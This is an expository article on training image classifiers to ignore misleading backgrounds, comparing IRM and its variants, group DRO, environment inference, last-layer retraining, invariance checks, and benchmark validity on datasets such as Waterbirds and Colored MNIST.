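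The original Colored MNIST experiment had the same problem. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by test accuracy and ERM's arbitrarily. The experiment therefore does not show that a developer without test pictures would know how strong to make the penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

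DomainBed is weaker evidence about backgrounds in particular. In one of its datasets, a network has to recognise sketches and cartoons after training partly on photographs, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt is realistic. The camera-trap images are the closest match to the problem of context. On these images, IRM and ERM were within a point of each other when the researchers chose settings without held-out environments, and IRM did slightly worse in the other two comparisons.

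### Has anything overtaken ERM since?

Researchers still use DomainBed's procedure. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows it and selects models using images from the training environments. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

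ERM is no longer the best method, but IRM has not overtaken it. On PACS, the dataset with sketches and cartoons, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists averages of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM. SAGM is a newer method that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining several networks, by averaging either their weights or their predictions, also beats ERM. These combinations do not test for invariance, and they require developers to train many networks.

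A method's advantage may depend largely on how much training can change the network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a causal method that beat the alternatives by an average of 2 to 4 points on three datasets when the researchers froze the main part of the network. When they trained the whole network, with photographs as the held-out environment in PACS, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest case for a network pretrained on ImageNet, so this comparison leaves little room for any method to outperform the others.

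### Repairs to IRM

Several groups have tried to keep IRM's aim while changing how they enforce it. In IRM games, Ahuja and colleagues train a separate classifier for each environment and average the classifiers to make predictions. They update the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. At equilibrium, no change to a single classifier would lower its environment's risk further. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of classifiers, the equilibria are exactly the predictors that meet the IRM condition. The game therefore avoids IRMv1's restriction to rescaling, but a classifier that relies on the landscape still passes if the landscape is equally reliable in every country.

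The game's main benefit in experiments was more consistent results across runs. On a coloured dataset of clothing, one version reached 70.2% test accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 55.3% and 12.4 points for IRMv1. But training did not settle on the same dataset for another version, which swung between a state that relied on colour, with 88% training accuracy, and one that hardly did, with about 75%. The researchers stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve, so a developer would have to know already that the state with lower training accuracy was better.

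Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises differences between the risks themselves:

minimise over f: Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β · variance of Rᵉ(f) across environments

With a large β, this solves the example with two clues, since the rule that ignores colour has a loss of 0.18 in both environments and any competitive rule that uses colour has unequal losses. But the method can penalise the right rule when some environments are noisier than others. In the earlier example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, it would strongly favour X₂, because the errors of the X₁ rule differ much more between the environments. The same problem could arise with wildlife cameras, because some cameras' pictures are harder to classify than others'. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that their failure results extend to this method.

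Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the IRM condition. IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every environment. They require the average output for a given label to be the same. Their practical version compares only the mean of output times label, which in the example with two clues gives

0.70a + 0.10b = 0.65a + 0.15b

This holds only if a = b, so colour cannot affect the output. For linear problems, they proved that the method removes all the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. This result requires the same number of environments as before, but does not assume normal distributions.

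Huh and Baidya's method requires the mix of labels and the distribution of the stable features to be the same in every environment. IRM does not require this, and cameras that record different proportions of each species do not meet the requirement. On an artificial dataset of shapes and textures, the method matched the 86% accuracy of a network trained without the misleading link. On camera-trap pictures of opossums and raccoons, it reached only 36%, against 38% for IRMv1 and 39% for ERM. All three did worse than guessing between the two animals. Huh and Baidya think that the backgrounds overlap too little for either kind of invariance to carry over. They also used a small network and 64 by 64 pixel pictures, so larger networks might do better.

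A fourth repair, from a group that again included Kartik Ahuja, adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much the representation retains about the picture. This pushes a network to discard scenery when the animal's shape is enough to classify it. The push is weaker when the shape is unclear and the scenery adds information. In Huh and Baidya's tests on shapes and textures, this method did much worse than their own, but the evidence is limited because they were testing a rival method.

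None of these repairs solves the case of the two countries with 85% each, because they all rely on differences between environments, and the landscape's relation to the label is the same in both countries.

### When the answer is in the data but hard to find

Even if the environments differ enough to identify the stable features, a computer might not be able to find them in a reasonable time. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, constructed problems of this kind. Each has many measured variables, and a hidden combination of a few of them predicts the label in every environment. Another variable also predicts the label, but how strongly it does so differs between environments. Data from two environments are enough to identify the hidden combination.

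Trying every combination would find the right one from a manageable number of examples, but the time required grows exponentially. Zhou and colleagues proved that any algorithm that succeeds in polynomial time, with a similar number of examples, would also solve a sparse-recovery problem (finding which few of many variables carry a signal) that they assume to be hard. Their assumption draws on the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network. Many researchers believe planted clique is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that its hardness implies their assumption.

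These problems are hard mainly because the predictive combination is hard to find. The spurious variable is easy to detect, because its correlation with the label changes between environments. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be infeasible in the worst case, but it gives little reason to think that separating animals from scenery is such a case, because neural networks already find features that predict animals well. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions that make the search tractable. One is that the spurious features have simple correlations with the label that visibly change between environments. They think Colored MNIST and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition, and they expect the subtler shifts in DomainBed to be harder.

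Their results on how much the environments differ are more useful in practice. In a simplified model, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious features differ between environments, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. In simulations, an algorithm identified 20% of the stable features when γ was 0.1 and all of them when γ was 0.6. In a separate test, using ten times as many examples raised the share identified from 70% to 100%.

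Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. If the correlations typically vary little, they advise collecting data from more diverse places before collecting more from the same ones. But this measurement cannot show which features are safe to rely on. If cows were on grass 85% of the time in both countries, neither the correlation for grass nor the correlation for cow shape would vary.

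## How does group distributionally robust optimisation test for it?

Even if cows stand on grass 85% of the time in both countries, 15% stand somewhere else. A classifier that relies on the landscape gets those cows wrong, and an analyst who knows which pictures show them can measure its accuracy on them. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a network to do well on such exceptions. It doesn't need environments that differ, but someone has to record the background of every training picture as well as its label.

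### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to have this information. They took bird photographs from CUB, a collection that gives each bird's species and outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background.

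| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looks only at the background is right on 95% of these 4,795 pictures.

In the test set, half of each kind of bird are on land and half on water, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. The researchers weight the groups by their shares of the training set when they report average accuracy. They also balanced the validation set, which they use to choose settings. It has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, although it is a quarter of the size. They acknowledge that a developer would find it harder to choose settings well if the validation data were as skewed as the training data.

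### Why the largest group loss covers every mixture

Write L_g(f) for the average loss of classifier f in group g. Group DRO is the problem

minimise over f: max over groups g of L_g(f)

Now suppose that the pictures a model meets in use come from the same groups in different proportions q_g. Its average loss there is

Σ_g q_g · L_g(f) ≤ max over groups g of L_g(f)

because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The two sides are equal when every picture comes from the worst group. Minimising the largest group loss is therefore the same as minimising the average loss under the least favourable mixture of groups.

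For example, a classifier might have a loss of 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.4 for landbirds on water, 0.9 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water. Its average loss is about 0.08 in the training proportions and 0.36 if the groups are equally common, and no mixture of the groups can raise it above 0.9. Group DRO tries to reduce this largest loss. Whether a developer should give the least favourable mixture that much weight depends on how the classifier will be used.

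The bound holds when the proportions of the existing groups change, but not when new backgrounds appear, so a low worst-group loss on Waterbirds doesn't guarantee a low loss on pictures of gulls in car parks. The bound also applies to the true loss in each group, which training has to estimate from a sample. For one group, that sample is 56 pictures.

### One step of the algorithm

The worst group can change as the network learns. An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest average loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found this approach unstable. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for each group and changes the weights gradually. In its simplest form, one step goes as follows:

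1. Choose a group at random, each with equal probability, and draw a training picture from it.
2. Calculate the network's loss ℓ on that picture.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower its loss on the picture, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, η is 0.1, and the first picture is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. That group's weight is multiplied by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, which makes it 0.305. After rescaling it is 0.289, and the other three are 0.237 each. If the next picture is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.05, its group's weight grows by half a percent before rescaling. If each group came up ten times and these losses stayed the same (2 for waterbirds on land, 0.05 for the rest), waterbirds on land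 would end up with about 70% of the total weight. In practice their loss falls as they get more weight in training, and their weight then grows more slowly.

The weights add less than 5% to the training time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters. Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence that the algorithm converges for them is experimental.

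### A network that fits everything leaves little to correct

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, with both methods. The table gives its accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

| Training | Method | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
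| Strong regularisation | ERM | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Strong regularisation | Group DRO | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Stopped after one pass | ERM | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Stopped after one pass | Group DRO | 93.2 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

With standard training, both networks classify every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Their training losses are close to zero in every group, so the average loss and the largest group loss are too, and neither method has much left to improve. Step 4 of the algorithm multiplies an adjustment by the group's weight, but a near-zero adjustment stays small whatever the weight. The network can memorise the 56 pictures without learning what a waterbird looks like, and then it fails on new pictures.

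Regularisation is any measure that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Here it was a penalty on large network weights, 10,000 times as strong as usual, which left the network unable to fit every training example. ERM fitted the rare groups poorly because they hardly affect the average error, and its worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO continued to fit the rare groups and reached 84.6%. Stopping after one pass through the training data had a similar effect.

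Sagawa and colleagues conclude that without strong regularisation group DRO does no better than ERM. This is true on CelebA, their other image dataset, where a network has to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities and gender is the misleading clue. Both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group. But the conclusion seems too strong for Waterbirds, where group DRO was 17 points better even with standard training. The group weights may have had some influence early in training, before the network had fitted all the pictures.

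Even the regularised network was much more accurate on the training pictures in the smallest group than on new pictures of the same kind. The gap was 15.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 in the largest group. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is an adjustable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and 0.03 for landbirds on land, the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

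Finally, the researchers tuned each method on the validation set and added a simpler method, reweighting, which draws pictures from each group equally often throughout training. Accuracy in the worst group was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell in the same order, from 97.0% to 95.1% to 93.5%. On Waterbirds, then, most of the benefit comes from knowing the groups, and the adaptive weights add about 3 points. The adaptive weights helped more on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, and group DRO reached 77.7%.

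### Is it only reweighting?

Before group DRO's results on Waterbirds, Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training for the worst case cannot find an invariant predictor. They considered methods that minimise the largest loss across training environments, and proved that, under some technical conditions, any solution is also a stationary point (a point where the slope is zero) of a weighted average of the environments' losses. So the method amounts to ERM with different weights, and if every weighting of the environments favours the spurious feature, the resulting predictor will use it.

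In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. The best rule gives X₂ a coefficient of 10/11 when σ² is 10 and 20/21 when σ² is 20, and any weighting of the two environments gives a coefficient between these. The environment with σ² = 20 has the larger error, so minimising the worst error gives 20/21, which is further from the invariant rule than ERM's 15/16. They conclude that such methods can only interpolate between the training environments, whereas IRM can extrapolate beyond them.

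Their argument holds when the groups are environments, but the result changes when each group is a pair of a label and a background. Colored MNIST shows this. Colour stands in for the background and predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time in training, while shape stands in for the animal and is correct 75% of the time. The table shows each rule's worst-case performance with the data split first by environment, then into four groups by label and colour.

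| Rule | Worst environment (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80 | 0 |
| Go by shape | 75 | 75 |

A classifier that uses colour scores better on the worst-case criterion when the training data is split by environment. If the data is split by group instead, a classifier that uses shape scores much better, because predicting from colour is always wrong in the two groups where colour and label disagree. The test environment, where colour is right only 10% of the time, is not a mixture of the two training environments. It is a mixture of the four groups, with disagreement between colour and label much more common than in training, so splitting by group turns Arjovsky and colleagues' extrapolation problem into interpolation.

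Group DRO needs more information than IRM. To form the groups, someone must already suspect colour and record it for every picture, while IRM needs only to know which environment each picture came from. IRM also cannot simply use the groups as its environments, because each group contains a single label. The probability of a cow is 1 among cows on grass and 0 among camels on grass, whatever features the network extracts, so only features that identify the animal without error could meet the IRM condition.

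In response to the claim about reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues agree that some weighting of the data yields the group DRO solution when the loss is convex, but they show that there may be no such weighting when it isn't. Their counterexample has two data points and a model with one parameter. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a different parameter value, with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

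For example, suppose three candidate models have losses of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6 on the two points. The third has the lowest worst-case loss. But no weighting selects it, because one of the first two models always has its loss of 1 on a point with at most half the weight, which gives it an average loss of at most 0.5. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem can still hold in such cases, because the slope of the weighted loss can be zero at a model that does not minimise it.

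The counterexample matters for neural networks, but it doesn't settle the original dispute. The example with X₁ and X₂ is linear and convex, so minimising the worst loss there amounts to reweighting, and it does choose X₂. On Waterbirds, plain reweighting by group achieves most of group DRO's improvement. Whether a worst-case method drops a misleading clue depends mainly on how someone has divided the data.

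Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups it is given are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without giving the algorithm the person's gender. They instead supplied a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and four attributes meant as distractions, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm had the right groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same regularisation.

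### Inferring the groups from a network's mistakes

Datasets often have no background labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) instead uses the bias of an ordinary network to divide the data. The method first trains a reference network with ERM and freezes it. It then gives each training picture a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities to maximise the frozen network's IRMv1 penalty. In other words, it looks for the division under which the reference network appears least invariant. Finally, it trains a new network from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

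Creager and colleagues proved that if the reference network uses only the landscape, the most damaging division puts pictures where landscape and label agree in one environment and pictures where they disagree in the other. Every picture with grass is then labelled "cow" in the first environment and none is in the second, so any method that compares the two would show that grass is not a stable clue. On Waterbirds, where the reference network used both bird and background, the inferred division was less clean, but most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land were placed in the same environment.

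Group DRO with the inferred environments scored 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. Its average accuracy was 96.9%, close to ERM's 97.3%. On Colored MNIST, IRM did slightly better with inferred environments (68.4%) than with the original ones (65.5%), which differ much less in how reliably colour predicts the label.

The method assumes that whatever feature ERM relies on is the wrong one. Creager and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying the share of labels flipped at random. With more than 20% flipped, ERM learned colour, and the inferred environments worked at least as well as the original ones. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better clue, ERM learned shape, and the method failed. The method cannot distinguish an object from a background, so applying it to a sound network could make that network worse.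 On Waterbirds, it worked better when the reference network was only partly trained. The researchers suspect this is because networks learn easy features, such as background colour, first.

Even methods of this kind usually need some group labels, because developers use them to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which presents a method intended to work without them, lists Creager and colleagues' method among those that need group labels for the validation set, while group DRO needs them for training.

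### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods retrain the whole network, on the assumption that it has learned the wrong features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this assumption is often false. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with ERM, then tested them on the usual pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

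| Training pictures | Usual backgrounds | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network that had never seen a waterbird on land got only 38.4% in its worst group, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such pictures. It had learned features of the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions. The network in the bottom row was trained on pictures without scenery, so it could not have learned a link between scenery and label, but it still scored only 75.2% once backgrounds appeared. Worst-group accuracy therefore probably also reflects some errors caused by unfamiliar clutter.

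If the network already contains the features, changing how it combines them should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network with ERM, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small set in which all the groups are the same size. The last layer is a weighted sum of the features, so fitting it is quick. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%.

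The comparison slightly favours the new method because it fits the last layer on the validation set, which has more waterbirds on land than the training set. Group DRO used the validation set only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such data should train on it. Their method also needs group labels only for this small set, not for the whole training set.

A stronger objection is that the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so their bird features may owe little to Waterbirds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with an easy top half, showing a 0 or a 1, and a harder bottom half, showing, for example, a coat or a dress. When the easy half agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could use the hard half almost as well as a network trained only on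 that half. The clearest failure came when the easy half always agreed with the label and the hard half was a photograph of a car or truck. ERM can therefore miss the object's features when a misleading clue always matches the label and is much simpler, but not in more ordinary cases.

The method also works on ImageNet-9. Training a whole network on random backgrounds had lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13 points. Kirichenko and colleagues instead refitted only the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet, using a mix of ordinary photographs and images with random backgrounds. Accuracy on random backgrounds improved, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly. They attribute this small drop to the help that backgrounds in ordinary photographs give in identifying the object.

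These results weaken one motive for IRM, which is meant to learn a representation that leaves out unstable features. A network can keep the background in its representation and still make little use of it when classifying.

### How the methods compare now

Group DRO remains a standard point of comparison, but recent papers report different scores for it on Waterbirds, whose labels contain some errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 90.6% in the worst group. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* lists 91.6%, compared with 92.3% for last-layer retraining. On MetaShift, group DRO drops to 67.1% and last-layer retraining to 72.8%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* measured 82.2% for group DRO on Waterbirds. Part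 of the spread may come from when training stops, since *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls the early-stopped version the most competitive.

Group DRO fails when the training data contains no exceptions to the usual backgrounds, because a group with no images has no loss for the method to weight more heavily. When *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* left landbirds on water and waterbirds on land out of the training set, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6%.

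More commonly, the training data contain a handful of exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, created this situation deliberately. They limited four of their five datasets to 800 training pictures, with 8 in each rare group, and 200 validation pictures, with 2 in each. They trained a small network from scratch with ERM, then tried to correct it with group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions.

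One of the three, RR-ClArC, finds the direction in the network's features that represents the misleading clue and penalises the network for responding to it. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each picture until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true label is unchanged, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with that label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when the methods that need group labels had correct ones. In the "one class" version of a dataset, the clue is skewed in only one of the two classes.

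| Task and misleading clue | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; brightness of the background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces; opacity of a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast of the hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| The same, one class | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
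| Stage of ovarian follicles; size of the follicle | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO usually helped, but it worsened the results on the smiling faces, and none of its scores comes near the 90% it reaches on Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective method overall. That ranking needs some caution because Bender helped to develop CFKD, and CFKD's teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked.

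The conditions were also unfavourable to the two older methods. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start from the same network and data, so they applied group DRO to a network already trained with ERM, and refitted the last layer on training pictures instead of new ones. In most cases that network already classified the rare training pictures correctly. Its loss on them was close to zero, which left little error to correct, as Sagawa and colleagues had found. Last-layer retraining did best on the follicles, the only dataset where the smallest group had 93 training pictures and the network had not already fitted them.

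Two validation pictures per rare group are also too few for choosing settings, since accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that, for the explanation-based methods they examined in detail, the settings with the best validation score sometimes did poorly on the test set. This problem doesn't show up on Waterbirds because its validation set is balanced.

They also tried to obtain the group labels automatically, by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced the network. This worked well for the brightness of a plain background. For the watermark, only 20% of the pictures assigned to one rare group belonged there. For gender in photographs of faces, the clusters were unusable, in part because the faces were often grouped by background colour.

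## Do the tests agree with one another?

A classifier that labels every picture "landbird" never changes its answer when the background changes, so its output invariance is perfect. But its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it mislabels every waterbird. Training can produce such a classifier. When Veitch and colleagues penalized the use of an irrelevant attribute too strongly, their text classifier gave every input the same label, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 0%.

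A classifier can also do well in every group without being invariant. Suppose it gets one tenth of birds wrong on land and a different tenth wrong on water, with the same error rates for landbirds and waterbirds. Its accuracy is 90% in all four groups, but its answer changes with the background for 20% of birds. Group accuracies can't reveal this, because each bird in Waterbirds appears on only one background.

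The table adds two more classifiers and the test of predictive invariance, with each classifier's answer used as its representation Φ. The comparison uses two hypothetical environments. Waterbirds are equally common in both, but the background matches the bird at different rates, such as 95% and 80%.

| Classifier | Answers that change with the background | Worst-group accuracy | Predictive invariance |
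|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "landbird" | 0% | 0% | Passes |
| Wrong on different tenths on land and on water | 20% | 90% | Passes |
| Uses only the background | 100% | 0% | Fails |
| Uses only the bird, right for 90% of each kind | 0% | 90% | Passes |

The last column depends heavily on how the environments differ. If the background matched the bird 95% of the time in both, all four classifiers would pass. If the matching rate stayed the same but waterbirds made up half the pictures in one environment and a tenth in the other, all four would fail, including the one that uses only the bird. When that classifier answers "waterbird", it is right 90% of the time in the first environment but only 50% in the second. Landbirds are nine times as common as waterbirds there, so the tenth of landbirds it mislabels are as numerous as the nine tenths of waterbirds it labels correctly.

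### Checking output invariance without editing pictures

Output invariance means that a classifier's output for a picture would be the same if the object had been photographed against a different background. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance, and they worked out what it implies for ordinary data, where each object is seen against only one background (Z). The implication depends on whether the label causes the picture or the picture causes the label.

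Sometimes the label causes the picture. A bird's species determines what the camera records, and a disease changes how a lung looks on an X-ray. An output-invariant classifier must then satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

which means that among pictures with the same label, its answers do not depend on the background. It should answer "waterbird" for the same share of waterbirds on land as on water.

In other cases the object causes the label. Imagine two packing houses that photograph the same mix of fruit. One has blue conveyor belts and lenient inspectors, who label the ripest 60% "ripe". The other has green belts and strict inspectors, who label only the ripest 40%. The belt's colour predicts the label, but only because both depend on the packing house. Where a common cause of this kind produces the link, an output-invariant classifier must satisfy

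f(X) ⊥ Z

so it should answer "ripe" equally often on both belts, whatever the inspectors decided.

These two conditions are generally incompatible. The table applies both conditions to two classifiers that ignore the background completely. One recognises every bird in the Waterbirds training set, and the other labels the ripest half of the fruit "ripe".

| Data | Background | Answers "waterbird" or "ripe", all pictures | The same, only pictures with that label |
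|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water | 85% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | Land | 2% | 100% |
| Fruit | Blue belt | 50% | 83% |
| Fruit | Green belt | 50% | 100% |

A developer who checked the Waterbirds classifier for f(X) ⊥ Z would wrongly conclude that it depended on the background. Its predictions correlate with the background only because most waterbirds are on water. Training the network to remove that correlation would be worse, since it would have to misclassify some birds to predict "waterbird" equally often on land and water. In the fruit example, the check within each label is the misleading one.

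A developer who knows that the object causes the label may still need to know how the data came about to choose the check. If the background is linked to the label only because of how people selected the pictures, the right condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on product reviews. In one experiment, a model had to predict whether a product was tagged as clothing while ignoring whether the review was positive. The product influences what the reviewer writes, so the right check is the one within each label. Penalising violations of the other check made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. In a second experiment, they planted an artificial clue in the words "the" and "a". Changing the clue altered as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the right penalty, but at least 2.8% with the wrong one. Making the wrong penalty strong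 enough to work also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews.

An invariant classifier must pass even the right check, but passing doesn't prove that a classifier is invariant. A classifier that gets a different tenth of the waterbirds wrong on each background passes, because it recognises 90% of them on either one. A classifier that always answers "landbird" also passes. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of data that show each object only once. Testing whether individual answers change requires showing the same object on different backgrounds.

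### Why benchmarks rank methods differently

Two benchmarks can rank methods differently even when both use worst-group accuracy. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published scores for 22 training methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++, which contains ordinary photographs of objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated. The scores were about equally spread out on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the disagreement can't be explained by one benchmark having become too easy to distinguish the methods.

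Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

1. ERM must fail on it, in the sense of doing much worse in some groups than in others.
2. Different methods must get different scores.
3. Its scores must agree more closely with those of similar benchmarks than with those of dissimilar ones.

The last criterion needs a measure of similarity. They use a statistic, K, that estimates how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

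K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted network) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ERM network) ]

Training for the reweighted network gives small groups more weight. K is large when this helps the worst group a lot, and near zero or negative when that group is hard for reasons other than its size. The table shows K and the three measurements. The last column shows how quickly agreement between benchmarks falls as their values of K move apart, so higher is better.

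| Dataset | K | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
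| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 meets none of the criteria, that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet only the first two, and that the other benchmarks are valid. Citybirds, their version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, gave almost the same results as the original.

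The dividing lines look rather arbitrary, though. The researchers built Animals vs. Plants to have no usable spurious correlation, yet it passes the first two criteria. Its spread between methods is less than a point larger than that of ImageNet-9, which fails. The verdict on ImageNet-9 concerns worst-group accuracy on its unedited photographs, so it doesn't count against the background gap, which compares edited versions of the photographs.

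K may explain the reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which suggests that its worst group is hard for reasons mostly unrelated to a spurious correlation. There is no particular reason to expect a method that corrects such correlations to do well there.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In a trial on eight datasets, this approach matched or beat two kinds of averaging on five of them. But it gained at most about 2 points over the usual practice of averaging across all benchmarks, and on MetaShift it did 3.6 points worse. It also requires group labels, which many developers don't have.

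### Faults in Waterbirds

Waterbirds does well on all three criteria, but none of them covers errors in the data. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some landbird species were labelled as waterbirds because their names were similar. They also found that some background photographs already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird.

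Label errors matter most among waterbirds on land, the rarest group in training and the one researchers watch most closely. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird and placed on a forest background is counted in this group. A network that correctly classifies it as a landbird is marked wrong, and the result looks the same as reliance on the forest. Some label errors come from CUB, the source of the bird photographs. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used corrected labels for CUB and dropped 252 pictures whose correct label was not among its 200 species. Confusing two species affects Waterbirds only if one is a waterbird and the other is a landbird.

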